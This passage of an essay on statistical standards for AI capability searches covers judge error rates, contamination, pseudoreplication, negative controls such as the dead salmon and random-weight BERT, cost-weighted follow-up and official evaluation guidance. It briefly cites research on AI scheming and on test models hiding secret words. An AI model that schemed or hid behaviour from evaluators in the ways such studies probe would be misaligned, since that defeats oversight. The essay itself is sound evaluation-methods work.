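and divides every statistic by λ. If λ is 1.2, a statistic of 30 falls to 25, and its p-value rises from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁷. However, the method applies one factor everywhere, although ancestry groups differ far more at some variants than at others. In very large samples, thousands of weak but real effects also raise the median.

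Principal components are the axes along which people's genomes differ most, and among Europeans the leading axes roughly match geography. Including each person's position on these axes in the analysis amounts to comparing people of similar ancestry. This corrects for broad differences in ancestry but can miss local or recent ones.

Within-family designs are the most secure. Siblings have the same parents, and each randomly inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene. If siblings with a variant are taller than siblings without it, ancestry can't be the reason. But families are harder to recruit and siblings differ at fewer variants, so these designs have less statistical power.

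Studies of height show what can happen when a little stratification remains. To test whether natural selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern ones, researchers compared their polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants, each weighted by its estimated effect on height. The scores rose from south to north by more than random drift would explain, and several teams reported this as evidence of selection. But *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics* points out that most of them took their weights from one source, the GIANT consortium, which had pooled 79 studies. Any bias in those weights would have appeared in the results of every team that used them.

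In 2019, two papers repeated the work with weights from UK Biobank, a single large study with a more uniform design. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* found the signal greatly weakened or absent, and concluded that the evidence no longer supported strong selection. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* found that signals based on many variants below the genome-wide significance threshold were extremely sensitive to stratification. Earlier researchers had been encouraged to see the signal grow as they added such variants.

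The bias grows because it adds up in full across variants, while random errors partly cancel. If stratification shifts each variant's estimated effect by a tenth of its standard error, always in the direction that favours the north, the shift is undetectable in any single variant. Over 10,000 independent variants, however, the total bias is 0.1 × 10,000/√10,000, or 10 standard errors of the total. A search report that merges fifty weak findings into one theme runs the same risk if one judge scored them all.

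### Judges and baselines

In a capability search, the judge is probably the most likely source of bias. If a target model can't do a task and the judge passes 5% of wrong answers, about 50 of 1,000 responses will pass. Against a baseline of 0%, a single pass is enough to reject the null hypothesis. Even against a baseline of 1%, 50 passes give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹, which would survive a Bonferroni correction for a million billion candidates. A retest with the same judge on 1,000 new prompts will produce about 50 passes again.

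The tester therefore needs to know how often the judge is wrong. If the judge passes a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the target model's true success rate is t, then

observed pass rate = st + f(1 − t), so t = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f).

If the judge passes 95% of correct answers (s) and 5% of wrong ones (f), an observed rate of 14% implies a true rate of 10%, and an observed rate of 5% implies a true rate of zero. Estimating f takes many answers known to be wrong. If the judge passes 5 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 2% to 11%, so a candidate capability with an observed rate of 10% might still be absent. f can also rise with task difficulty, as it seems to have done for Lu and colleagues, and an estimate from easy tasks would then be too low for hard ones.

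A retest with the same judge can't reveal the judge's bias. Madras and colleagues used one model both to search and to verify, and assumed that the noise would be roughly the same both times. That is reasonable, but a consistent scoring error would also be the same both times. One of their verified findings is that an image model draws right-handed people more often in athletic sports than in everyday tasks such as peeling fruit. This may well be true, but a pitcher's throwing arm is easier to see than the hand that holds a peeler. A judge that handles unclear images differently from clear ones would produce the same gap in the search and in the retest. Having people label a hundred of the images would be an easy check.

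Code can also be biased. In the recipe task, a program counts the words in English and French recipes. It counts "olive oil" as two words, but it counts "huile d'olive" as two if it splits text only at spaces and as three if it also splits at apostrophes.

A retest may also reuse the original test's baseline. In the hedging task, the searcher's instructions set the baseline at 33%, so a topic counts as overconfident if more than a third of the answers contain no hedging words. If a model left out hedges in 40% of its answers on every topic, every topic would pass with enough data, although none would be unusual. In the mirror task, one published claim is that the image model gpt-image-2 completes circles correctly more than 90% of the time. It succeeded in all 100 retests, which gives a p-value of about 0.00003 against a 90% baseline. The published p-value is 0.047, which fits a baseline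 of 97%, so the verifier may have chosen its own baseline.

### Leaked tasks and unequal prompts

Training data may contain the test tasks, a problem that AI researchers call contamination. If 30% of the tasks in a public test have leaked and the target model answers those from memory, but it can solve only 10% of the rest, it will score about 37% on the original sample and on any fresh sample from the same test. Results on newly written tasks are better evidence, though less so when the searcher is a language model trained on much the same text as the target, because it may reproduce tasks from that text.

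Tests for contamination can themselves be biased. A common method compares how well a model predicts a suspect text with how well it predicts control texts that it can't have seen. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tried this on twelve famous lines. With the smallest of three OLMo-2 models, the AUC was 0.83 when the controls were copies of the lines with a word or two changed, and 0.94 when they were modern sentences written for the study.

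Only the controls had changed. The modern sentences may differ from the famous lines in style, or the altered copies may be so close to the originals that the model partly recognises them. Twelve lines are too few to tell. An auditor could still make contamination look more certain by choosing controls unlike the suspect texts.

When a claim compares two groups of prompts, unequal wording between the groups causes the AI equivalent of stratification. Madras and colleagues also verified that prompts for a gentle or docile cat produce more orange cats than prompts for an aggressive one. If the model that writes the prompts tends to put gentle cats on sunny sofas and aggressive ones in alleys, the setting could cause the difference in colour. In the retest, the same model writes new prompts from the same claim, so it may well repeat those settings.

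Matched pairs solve this by varying one property at a time. For example, "a gentle cat on a windowsill" and "an aggressive cat on a windowsill" differ only in temperament. Similarly, the recipe task compares recipes for the same dish in both languages, and a request may include a word such as "quick" or "detailed" only if its partner does. Comparing models is simpler because both can receive identical prompts. Pope and colleagues did this, and *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) did it with 1,000 prompts from real conversations between users and chatbots.

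### Counting responses instead of prompts

Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, because an easy prompt succeeds nearly every time and a hard one seldom does. Let ρ be the correlation between two responses to one prompt. It would be 0.5 if, for instance, half the prompts succeeded about 85% of the time and the other half about 15%. With m responses to each prompt, every response is correlated with m − 1 others, and the variance of the overall success rate is larger than it would be for independent responses by a factor of

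design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 responses by sending each of 50 prompts 20 times, and the correlation between responses to the same prompt, ρ, is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 responses carry as much information as about 95 independent ones. Sending the same prompts more often hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent responses can never exceed 50/0.5 = 100. One response to each of 100 different prompts would give slightly more information than the original 1,000 responses.

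A tester who treats the 1,000 responses as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of about 3.2. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level then passes a false candidate 31% of the time, and even a test at the 5 × 10⁻⁸ level passes one about 5% of the time. A retest on new prompts draws a fresh sample, but if the tester again treats the responses as independent, it also passes a false candidate 31% of the time. It is safer to average the responses to each prompt and analyse the 50 averages.

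TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, or about 54 for each of the 15 groups Pope and colleagues divided it into, so they collected 20 to 100 responses to each question. This repetition does no harm if the two models being compared are identical, since both answer the same questions. But if the models differ, a large difference on a few questions in a group could be mistaken for a difference across the group's whole topic.

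Biologists made the same mistake in single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in thousands of separate cells from a few people. Cells from one person are correlated, but many researchers counted each cell as a separate subject, an error statisticians call pseudoreplication. *Perspectives on rigor and reproducibility in single cell genomics* reports that p-values near 10⁻¹⁰⁰ are not unusual in comparisons of half a dozen samples. *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings* warns that pseudoreplication can raise the false discovery rate far above its nominal level, because the correction starts from p-values that are already wrong.

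The mistake can change what a study concludes. *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq* reanalysed the first such dataset on Alzheimer's disease. The original researchers had found most of the affected genes in neurons, which supplied most of the cells, and only 3% in microglia, the brain's immune cells. With patients as the unit of analysis, 96% of the affected genes were in microglia, the cell type that recent work links most closely to genetic risk for the disease.

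Some researchers now use the cell-by-cell test only to suggest candidates. *Redistribution of peripheral blood immune cell subsets and remodeling of intercellular communication*, a study of Behçet's disease, describes its cell-level results as a discovery screen. It then repeats the analysis with one value per donor and checks the main findings in two independent datasets.

### When every difference is significant

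With enough data, a test will reject any null hypothesis that isn't exactly true. If the baseline is 20% and a model's true rate is 20.5%, 100 queries will almost never reveal the difference. With a million queries, the measured rate will typically be more than 12 standard errors above the baseline.

Very few null hypotheses are exactly true. Turkheimer (2019), in *Statistical and Structural Replication*, is willing to assume that every common variant would be significantly associated with every behavioural trait in a large enough sample. A genome-wide study of dog ownership will therefore always find something, and he considers a method uninformative if it can't fail. In brain imaging, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, think a response of exactly zero is unlikely anywhere in the grey matter.

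For this reason, the tester should decide how large a difference would matter and test against that. If a behaviour is worth reporting only when its rate is at least 10 points above a baseline of 20%, the null hypothesis is that the rate is at most 30%. An observed rate of 24% in 10,000 responses is 10 standard errors above 20%, but it fails this test. The frozen claim should state the minimum difference, because someone who has already seen the 24% could choose a minimum of three points so that the result passes.

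The right minimum effect size depends on the consequences. A ten-point change in the length of summaries may not matter, whereas a model that gives dangerous instructions in 0.1% of conversations would do so a million times in a billion conversations. The minimum should also exceed any bias the tester can't rule out. If the judge's error rate might differ by three points between two groups of prompts, a two-point difference between them could come entirely from the judge's errors, however small its p-value.

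If a search has no stated minimum effect size, the number of judgements per description determines the smallest effect that can pass. In the search by Pope and colleagues, a description tested with 400 judgements needed an AUC of about 0.60 to pass on its own. They calculate that with 80 judgements it would need about 0.72. By the same formula, an AUC of 0.52 would pass with 10,000 judgements. They used 120 judgements per description for the model trained on reasoning and 400 for the unlearned model, so the smallest difference that could count as a discovery differed between the two.

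Taylor and colleagues also object to hiding results that miss a threshold, because readers tend to take a blank area of a brain map as evidence of no effect. They recommend showing weaker results faintly and reporting effect sizes wherever possible. The equivalent for a capability search would be to publish the observed rate and its confidence interval for every candidate, including those that missed the threshold.

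### Searching where there is nothing to find

It is hard to list every possible bias in advance. Negative controls make such a list unnecessary because any discovery in a control must be false, whatever the cause, though different controls expose different faults.

| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a model with an exact copy of itself | Uncounted comparisons; a searcher that always fills its list | A judge that tells real models apart by some trait the claim doesn't mention |
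| Shuffle the group labels | Tests that treat related responses as independent | Unequal wording, since shuffling mixes the two kinds of prompt |
| Give the judge answers known to be wrong | The judge's false pass rate | Leaked tasks |
| Analyse a network with random weights | Patterns that don't depend on anything the model learned | Several explanations that fit the trained model equally well |

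The control has to preserve the structure of the real data. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* simulated subjects with no real difference between them and randomly labelled each one "control" or "treatment". Methods that counted each cell as a separate sample still found hundreds of differing genes. Shuffling individual cells instead of whole subjects would have hidden this fault. According to *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, earlier comparisons of the software had hidden it in a similar way by simulating cells as if they were independent. In a capability search, preserving the structure means shuffling whole prompts together with all their responses.

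Controls also give a rough error rate. If a search produces eight findings on a real pair of models and six on a model and its copy, perhaps three-quarters of the eight are false. A control run with no false findings also needs to be repeated, because even after 20 such runs, the true chance of a false finding in any one run could still be as high as 14%.

### The dead salmon

In the best-known negative control, from 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content. A scan divides the brain into many small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. At a significance level of 0.001, testing 50,000 voxels this way produces about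 50 false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a counterpart in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity explains its behaviour. The researchers used a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activity that correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activity, also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

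A correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, as it would have for the salmon. The probe is a harder case because even a random network responds differently to "awful" and "wonderful". Its activity therefore contains information about sentiment, which the probe can find again in new sentences. The mistake is to infer that the network has learned to recognise sentiment. The effect is large compared with chance but not compared with other random networks, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing results with those from random networks. For example, a researcher could run the same probe on 99 random networks and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. With probes, this kind of test removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller.

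The paper describes a deeper problem that even this test doesn't solve. A network can contain several pathways that would each produce the same behaviour, so several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. More data of the same sort can't distinguish between them. Researchers have to intervene on the network in more specific ways, or restrict which explanations they will accept.

A statistically sound discovery can also fail to support the use people make of it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features of trained language models with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, then switched them off. In one example, the model had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349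 to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards, but association also predicted effects poorly across four pairs of models and autoencoders. It gave the correct direction of change in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for the model's gradients. Enkhbayar's knockoffs also select features by association, so they too leave open how switching off a selected feature would change the model's output.

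### Controls in published searches

Most published searches have used partial controls. Kutsyk and Zieliński included a model with no hidden behaviour, and Huang and colleagues ran POPPER on scrambled data. Both controls produced false findings that would otherwise have been hard to recognise as false.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses decoys. Each of its test models hides a different secret word, and the method describes in words how a model's internal activity differs from that of the original model. A description that names another test model's word is a false positive. For versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the descriptions named the right word 35.8% of the time on average in the final test set, though the words "flag" and "flame" rarely appeared. Decoys show whether a method has detected a particular model's secret or just tends to mention likely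 secrets.

Madras and colleagues tested DISCO on simulated behaviours, where they knew which candidates were real. This checks the statistics but not bias from a judge or prompts, because the simulation has neither. Lu and colleagues collected human ratings and repeated their runs, but neither check shows what their search would report about a model with nothing surprising to find. Pope and colleagues could cheaply add the missing comparison of a model with its exact copy. Using all three prompt collections, they would need to test 200 descriptions, which would cost about $18 plus the cost of generating the responses.

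## Setting a standard of evidence for capability searches

Any genetics laboratory can apply the same significance threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁸, to any trait. AI evaluators have no equivalent for capability searches, and the conditions that made a single threshold possible in genetics hold only partly for language models.

### Which conditions carry over

The genome-wide threshold is based on a count of independent tests. Nobody has a comparable count for a language model, and any count would depend on how finely its author divided the skills, since arithmetic, for example, could be counted as one capability or a thousand.

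A tester who searches a fixed catalogue can still set a threshold for that catalogue. Carlson's 5,420 concepts give a Bonferroni limit of about 9 × 10⁻⁶. But a dictionary ten times as large would need a limit ten times as strict, and neither dictionary is equivalent to the whole genome. The genome-wide threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ would also be needlessly strict for a search with 20 candidates. No single threshold suits every search, because the sensible correction depends on what each one tested and how.

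A genetic variant also has a fixed position in the genome, so two laboratories can check that they are testing the same one, whereas a researcher can reword the description of a capability. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. The simulation covered 2,430 versions of the experiment, which differed in the model family, instructions, questions and handling of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happen to agree and present the effect as robust. Geneticists require a replication to test the same variant, and the nearest equivalent for capabilities is to fix the claim before retesting it.

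New trials are usually cheap for AI evaluators, which is a large advantage. Detecting the strongest known depression variant at genome-wide significance takes about 172,000 people, while a few hundred more short responses from a model may cost pennies. However, Vaccaro points out that cheap trials also make it easy to try one configuration after another until something works. Human studies are partly protected from this because recruiting people is expensive.

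Findings about AI models are harder to retest than findings about the human genome, which will be much the same in ten years, because a provider can update or withdraw a model overnight. Even an unchanged model may behave differently from one week to the next. Epoch AI reports in *why benchmarking is hard* that bugs and instabilities at the companies serving the models cause more evaluation errors than anything else, especially with new models. If a retest fails, the finding may have been false or the model may have changed. Open-weight models avoid most of this problem because anyone can keep an exact copy of the weights.

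Another difference is that many hospitals can recruit patients with a given disease, while a single company decides who may test its unreleased model. According to Open Philanthropy, which funds AI research, outside evaluators already face significant limits on access, and tighter security will make access more difficult.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers publicly register an analysis, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, since they can't have tuned their prompts to that model. In one test, models judged which of two days of eating contained fewer calories, using data in which the two days had the same average. A configuration counted as "hacked" if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. In 72.7% of these cases, the same configuration failed to reach 53%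 on the next model.

Luck could explain most of that. With 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would reach 53% only about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of lucky results would fail a second test. The protocol is still useful, since much of its purpose is to block lucky results. But it suits studies that use a model as a measuring instrument. A capability search studies the model itself, and the next model may lack a quirk that the original really has. Testing the next model shows how general a finding is, but a failure there doesn't refute the original claim.

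### What a finite number of tests can certify

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) define a capability relative to a task family (all the tasks a claim covers) and a rule for summarising performance on those tasks. Under this definition, the claim that a model "can add" is incomplete until it specifies which numbers it covers and whether it concerns the average case or every case. They ask when a finite number of tests can establish such a claim.

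Averages are the favourable case. Suppose a tester wants to estimate a model's error rate in m settings, such as medical, legal and school questions, each to within a margin of ε. If the settings have nothing in common, the tester can do little better than test each one separately, which takes at least on the order of m/ε² responses. If they overlap, one pool of prompts can serve them all. The tester draws prompts from the pool and, for each setting, gives more weight to those that are commoner there. The number of responses needed is then on the order of

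(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the accepted chance that any of the estimates misses by more than ε, and V measures how far the most unusual setting departs from the pool. If each of 1,000 settings is a different half of the pool, V is at most 1. Ignoring constants, sharing the pool then takes about 500 times fewer responses than testing every setting separately with the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the tester knows the whole task family beforehand, though, and a searcher that invents candidates as it goes does not.

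A claim that a model *always* gets something right is much harder to establish. Suppose a model adds two whole numbers below 2²⁰ (about a million), which allows about 1.1 trillion possible pairs. If it fails on a single unbroken block of a million pairs, a tester who tries 100,000 random pairs has a 91% chance of seeing no failure. Wu and colleagues prove that choosing the questions more cleverly doesn't solve the problem, because the block could be anywhere. A small circuit that compares the input with two fixed limits would produce this fault, so the model wouldn't have to be strange to have it.

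The same 100,000 successes do support a claim about the model's average accuracy. The tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.003% of random pairs, although it could still get about 33 million pairs wrong.

The impossibility result applies to broad classes of model under black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the responses. Knowing more about the model's structure can help. For example, a parity function reports whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. If a tester knew that a model computed some parity function, a few random tests would reveal whether it used the wrong bits, because a wrong choice would make it fail on half of all inputs. Wu and colleagues expect language models to be more like the models that are hard to test.

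If a model doesn't explain how to make a nerve agent in response to any of 10,000 independent prompts from a stated source, its rate of doing so for prompts of that kind is below about 0.03%. Black-box tests can't establish that the model never gives such an explanation.

### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

The main argument for tolerating false alarms is that missing a dangerous capability can do more harm. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, similarly recognise the precautionary principle where scientific data are incomplete. They also agree to leave a safety margin, partly in case their tests failed to bring out everything a model can do.

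But false alarms do harm too. Checking one candidate on long agent tasks can cost thousands of dollars, whether or not the candidate is real. People who have investigated several false alarms will probably take the next one less seriously. A false finding can also lead to a wrong decision about a model, because developers who follow the code must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary if they judge a risk unacceptable.

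Medical researchers have a standard way to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, and who should therefore order a biopsy when the probability of such a cancer is above 10%. Since 10% means odds of 1 to 9, the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

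The same reasoning works for a candidate behaviour. Let p be the probability that it is real, M the cost of missing it if it is real, and F the cost of following it up if it is not. Follow-up is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently M/F > (1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.1, the right-hand side is 9, so a candidate with a 10% chance of being real is worth following up if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the follow-up would detect a real behaviour only 80% of the time, a miss has to be more than about 11 times as bad.

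This rule does not depend on statistical significance. Vickers and colleagues give the example of someone hurrying home who has data on two bus routes that average 30 and 35 minutes. That person should take the faster route even if the difference is not significant.

The novel-summary example, in which 50 of 1,000 candidates are real, shows where the rule would put the cutoff.

| Long summaries out of 20 | Probability that the candidate is real | Follow up if M/F is above |
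|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 56 |
| 7 | 7% | 14 |
| 8 | 22% | 3.5 |
| 9 | 53% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 11 | 95% | 0.05 |

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the tester should follow up every candidate that scores 8 or more. If it is 20 times as bad, the cutoff falls to 7, which adds about four real candidates and 52 false ones to the list.

Publishing a false claim, however, usually does more harm than holding back a true one until more evidence is available. If it does 19 times as much harm, a claim needs at least a 95% probability of being true before it is published. A score of 11 gives a probability of 94.8%, so the cutoff is 12. With the same data, a score of 8 can therefore justify a retest, but a public claim needs at least 12. Using a looser rule for follow-up does little harm as long as nobody presents the follow-up list as a list of discoveries.

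Geneticists already use rules of both kinds. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Overlap Analysis of Epidemiologically Linked Traits*, "discovery mode" means treating a miss as worse than a false discovery, which suits a list of candidates for follow-up better than a definitive list. *Credibility of genetic predictors for antiepileptic drug resistance* treats a miss as four times as bad as a false discovery, so it counts an association as noteworthy even if the estimated probability that it is false is nearly 80%. By contrast, *Genetic Variants in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Antibody-Associated Vasculitis* requires a false positive report probability below 20%, and considers results from genome-wide meta-analyses only if they pass a p-value threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

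The rule's weak point is p, which depends on the share of the searcher's proposals that are real. If 5% are real and the cost ratio is nine, the data need to favour the candidate by a factor of only 2.1 (19/9). If one in 1,000 is real, the same cost ratio requires a factor of 111. Two testers who agree about the costs and the data could still disagree about whether to follow up because they assume different values of p.

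If missing a catastrophic capability would be a million times worse than a false alarm, any candidate with a one-in-a-million chance of being real deserves follow-up, and an imaginative searcher can come up with such candidates indefinitely. A tester with a limited budget has to rank candidates by p × M per dollar of follow-up, where p is the probability that the capability is real and M is the harm from missing it, and stop when the money runs out. Assigning M to types of behaviour before the search is safer, because a striking transcript can make almost anything seem dangerous.

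### Three grades of evidence

No standards body seems to have adopted grades of evidence for capability searches. The scheme below is a proposal that combines the statistical methods with the replication criteria geneticists set out in 2007.

| Grade | Evidence | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The search proposed it, and it passed a loose rule | A retest, or a private warning to the developer |
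| Confirmed | It passed a frozen test on new prompts, after correction for every candidate retested | A public claim about that version of the model |
| Independently replicated | A second team, using its own prompts and judge, found an effect in the same direction and above the stated minimum size | Lasting rules, and research that builds on the finding |

A search with valid error control throughout, such as DISCO, could reach the second grade without a separate stage. The grades describe the evidence, not how a developer should respond to it. A developer could reasonably delay a release over a mere candidate if the behaviour would be dangerous and a retest takes only a day.

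Each grade needs its own disclosures. For a candidate, the tester should report how many candidates the searcher proposed (including those it discarded), how many tests it ran (including revisions), and why it stopped. A search that ended when its budget ran out is easier to interpret than one that ended when it had ten findings. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, recommends that any report of a striking example also state how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. This takes one extra line in a report and would prevent many failure cases from being mistaken for failure modes.

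For a confirmed finding, the tester should also report the frozen claim, the exact model version, the judge's error rates and the candidates that failed. Readers need the failures to judge how many of the successes could be due to luck. Suppose 60 candidates are tested for confirmation at a significance level of 0.05 with no further correction. If 25 pass, luck probably accounts for no more than about three of them. If only four pass, luck could account for most of them, but a reader who sees only the four successes has no way to know that.

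A replication report should state what the second team shared with the first, such as the model used as the judge. It should also list any other replication attempts, including failures. When a provider updates a model, confirmed findings about it should become candidates again, though promising ones.

Researchers can put much of this in a preregistration, a public plan they file before collecting the data. In Vaccaro's template, they report the verbatim prompts, the judge's model and instructions, how they treat refusals, and the history of pilot tests. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one isn't necessarily wrong, but readers need to know about it because the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected result.

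*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies two standards of evidence. It corrects its primary tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and reports the others as exploratory, with uncorrected p-values. This division is safe only if researchers choose the primary tests before seeing any results. Otherwise they could relabel failed tests as exploratory, which would shorten the primary list and loosen the correction for the tests that remain on it.

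### What official guidance covers

Most official guidance concerns tests chosen in advance. The European Commission's code comes closest to covering capability searches. Its Measure 3.2 requires developers to include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's capabilities and emergent properties. Appendix 3, which sets the quality standard for evaluations, does not include this requirement. It requires internal validity (accurate results in the test setting), external validity (results that indicate how the model behaves elsewhere) and reproducibility.

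The code's glossary gives examples of ways to demonstrate internal validity, which include large samples, measures of statistical significance and power, and keeping test data out of training, but not correcting for the number of tests. The general requirement that results be "free from methodological shortcomings" arguably covers this correction, but it gives developers no specific rule. The code also does not apply Appendix 3 to the lighter automated evaluations that developers run between full assessments.

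Other provisions would support a system of grades. Developers must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so they can't show only the most vivid transcripts. Unless a model is similar to one already judged safe, they must also give independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators who follow the disclosure rules can publish what they find, and the developer can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. These rules would allow independent replication on models that outsiders could not otherwise test.

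The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, mainly of capabilities. It does not cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way (propensity tests), red-teaming, building new evaluations or interpreting results, which together make up most of a capability search.

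Several of the Network's recommendations would still help a searcher. It recommends that evaluators record the settings they tried and discarded, check the judge against human ratings, and treat preregistration as best practice. It also recommends using separate data for adjusting a test and for the final result, and suggests 70% to 80% of the items for adjustment and 20% to 30% for the result. With 100 prompts, that would leave 20 to 30 for the result, enough to detect only large differences from the baseline, though the Network says the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages.

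In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST AI 800-3, which *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarised the following month, covers the statistics and distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a particular set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

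The statistical model in AI 800-3 also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions. They tended to get the same questions about tables of data right or wrong each time, but their answers to any one question about logical validity varied more. A tester who repeats prompts could use the same method to avoid treating every response as independent. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced as a draft in August, is broader and sets out four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals.

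RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) suggests how to design, implement, run and document an evaluation, aiming for the same three qualities as Appendix 3. It focuses on benchmarks and on human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and the context of use it represents.

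The European code would be the natural place for a rule on multiple tests, since it already requires the open-ended testing that makes such a rule necessary. Adding two examples to the glossary would probably be enough: disclosing how many candidates a search tested, and correcting for that number or confirming the findings on new data. The chairs who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and the Commission could add the examples then.
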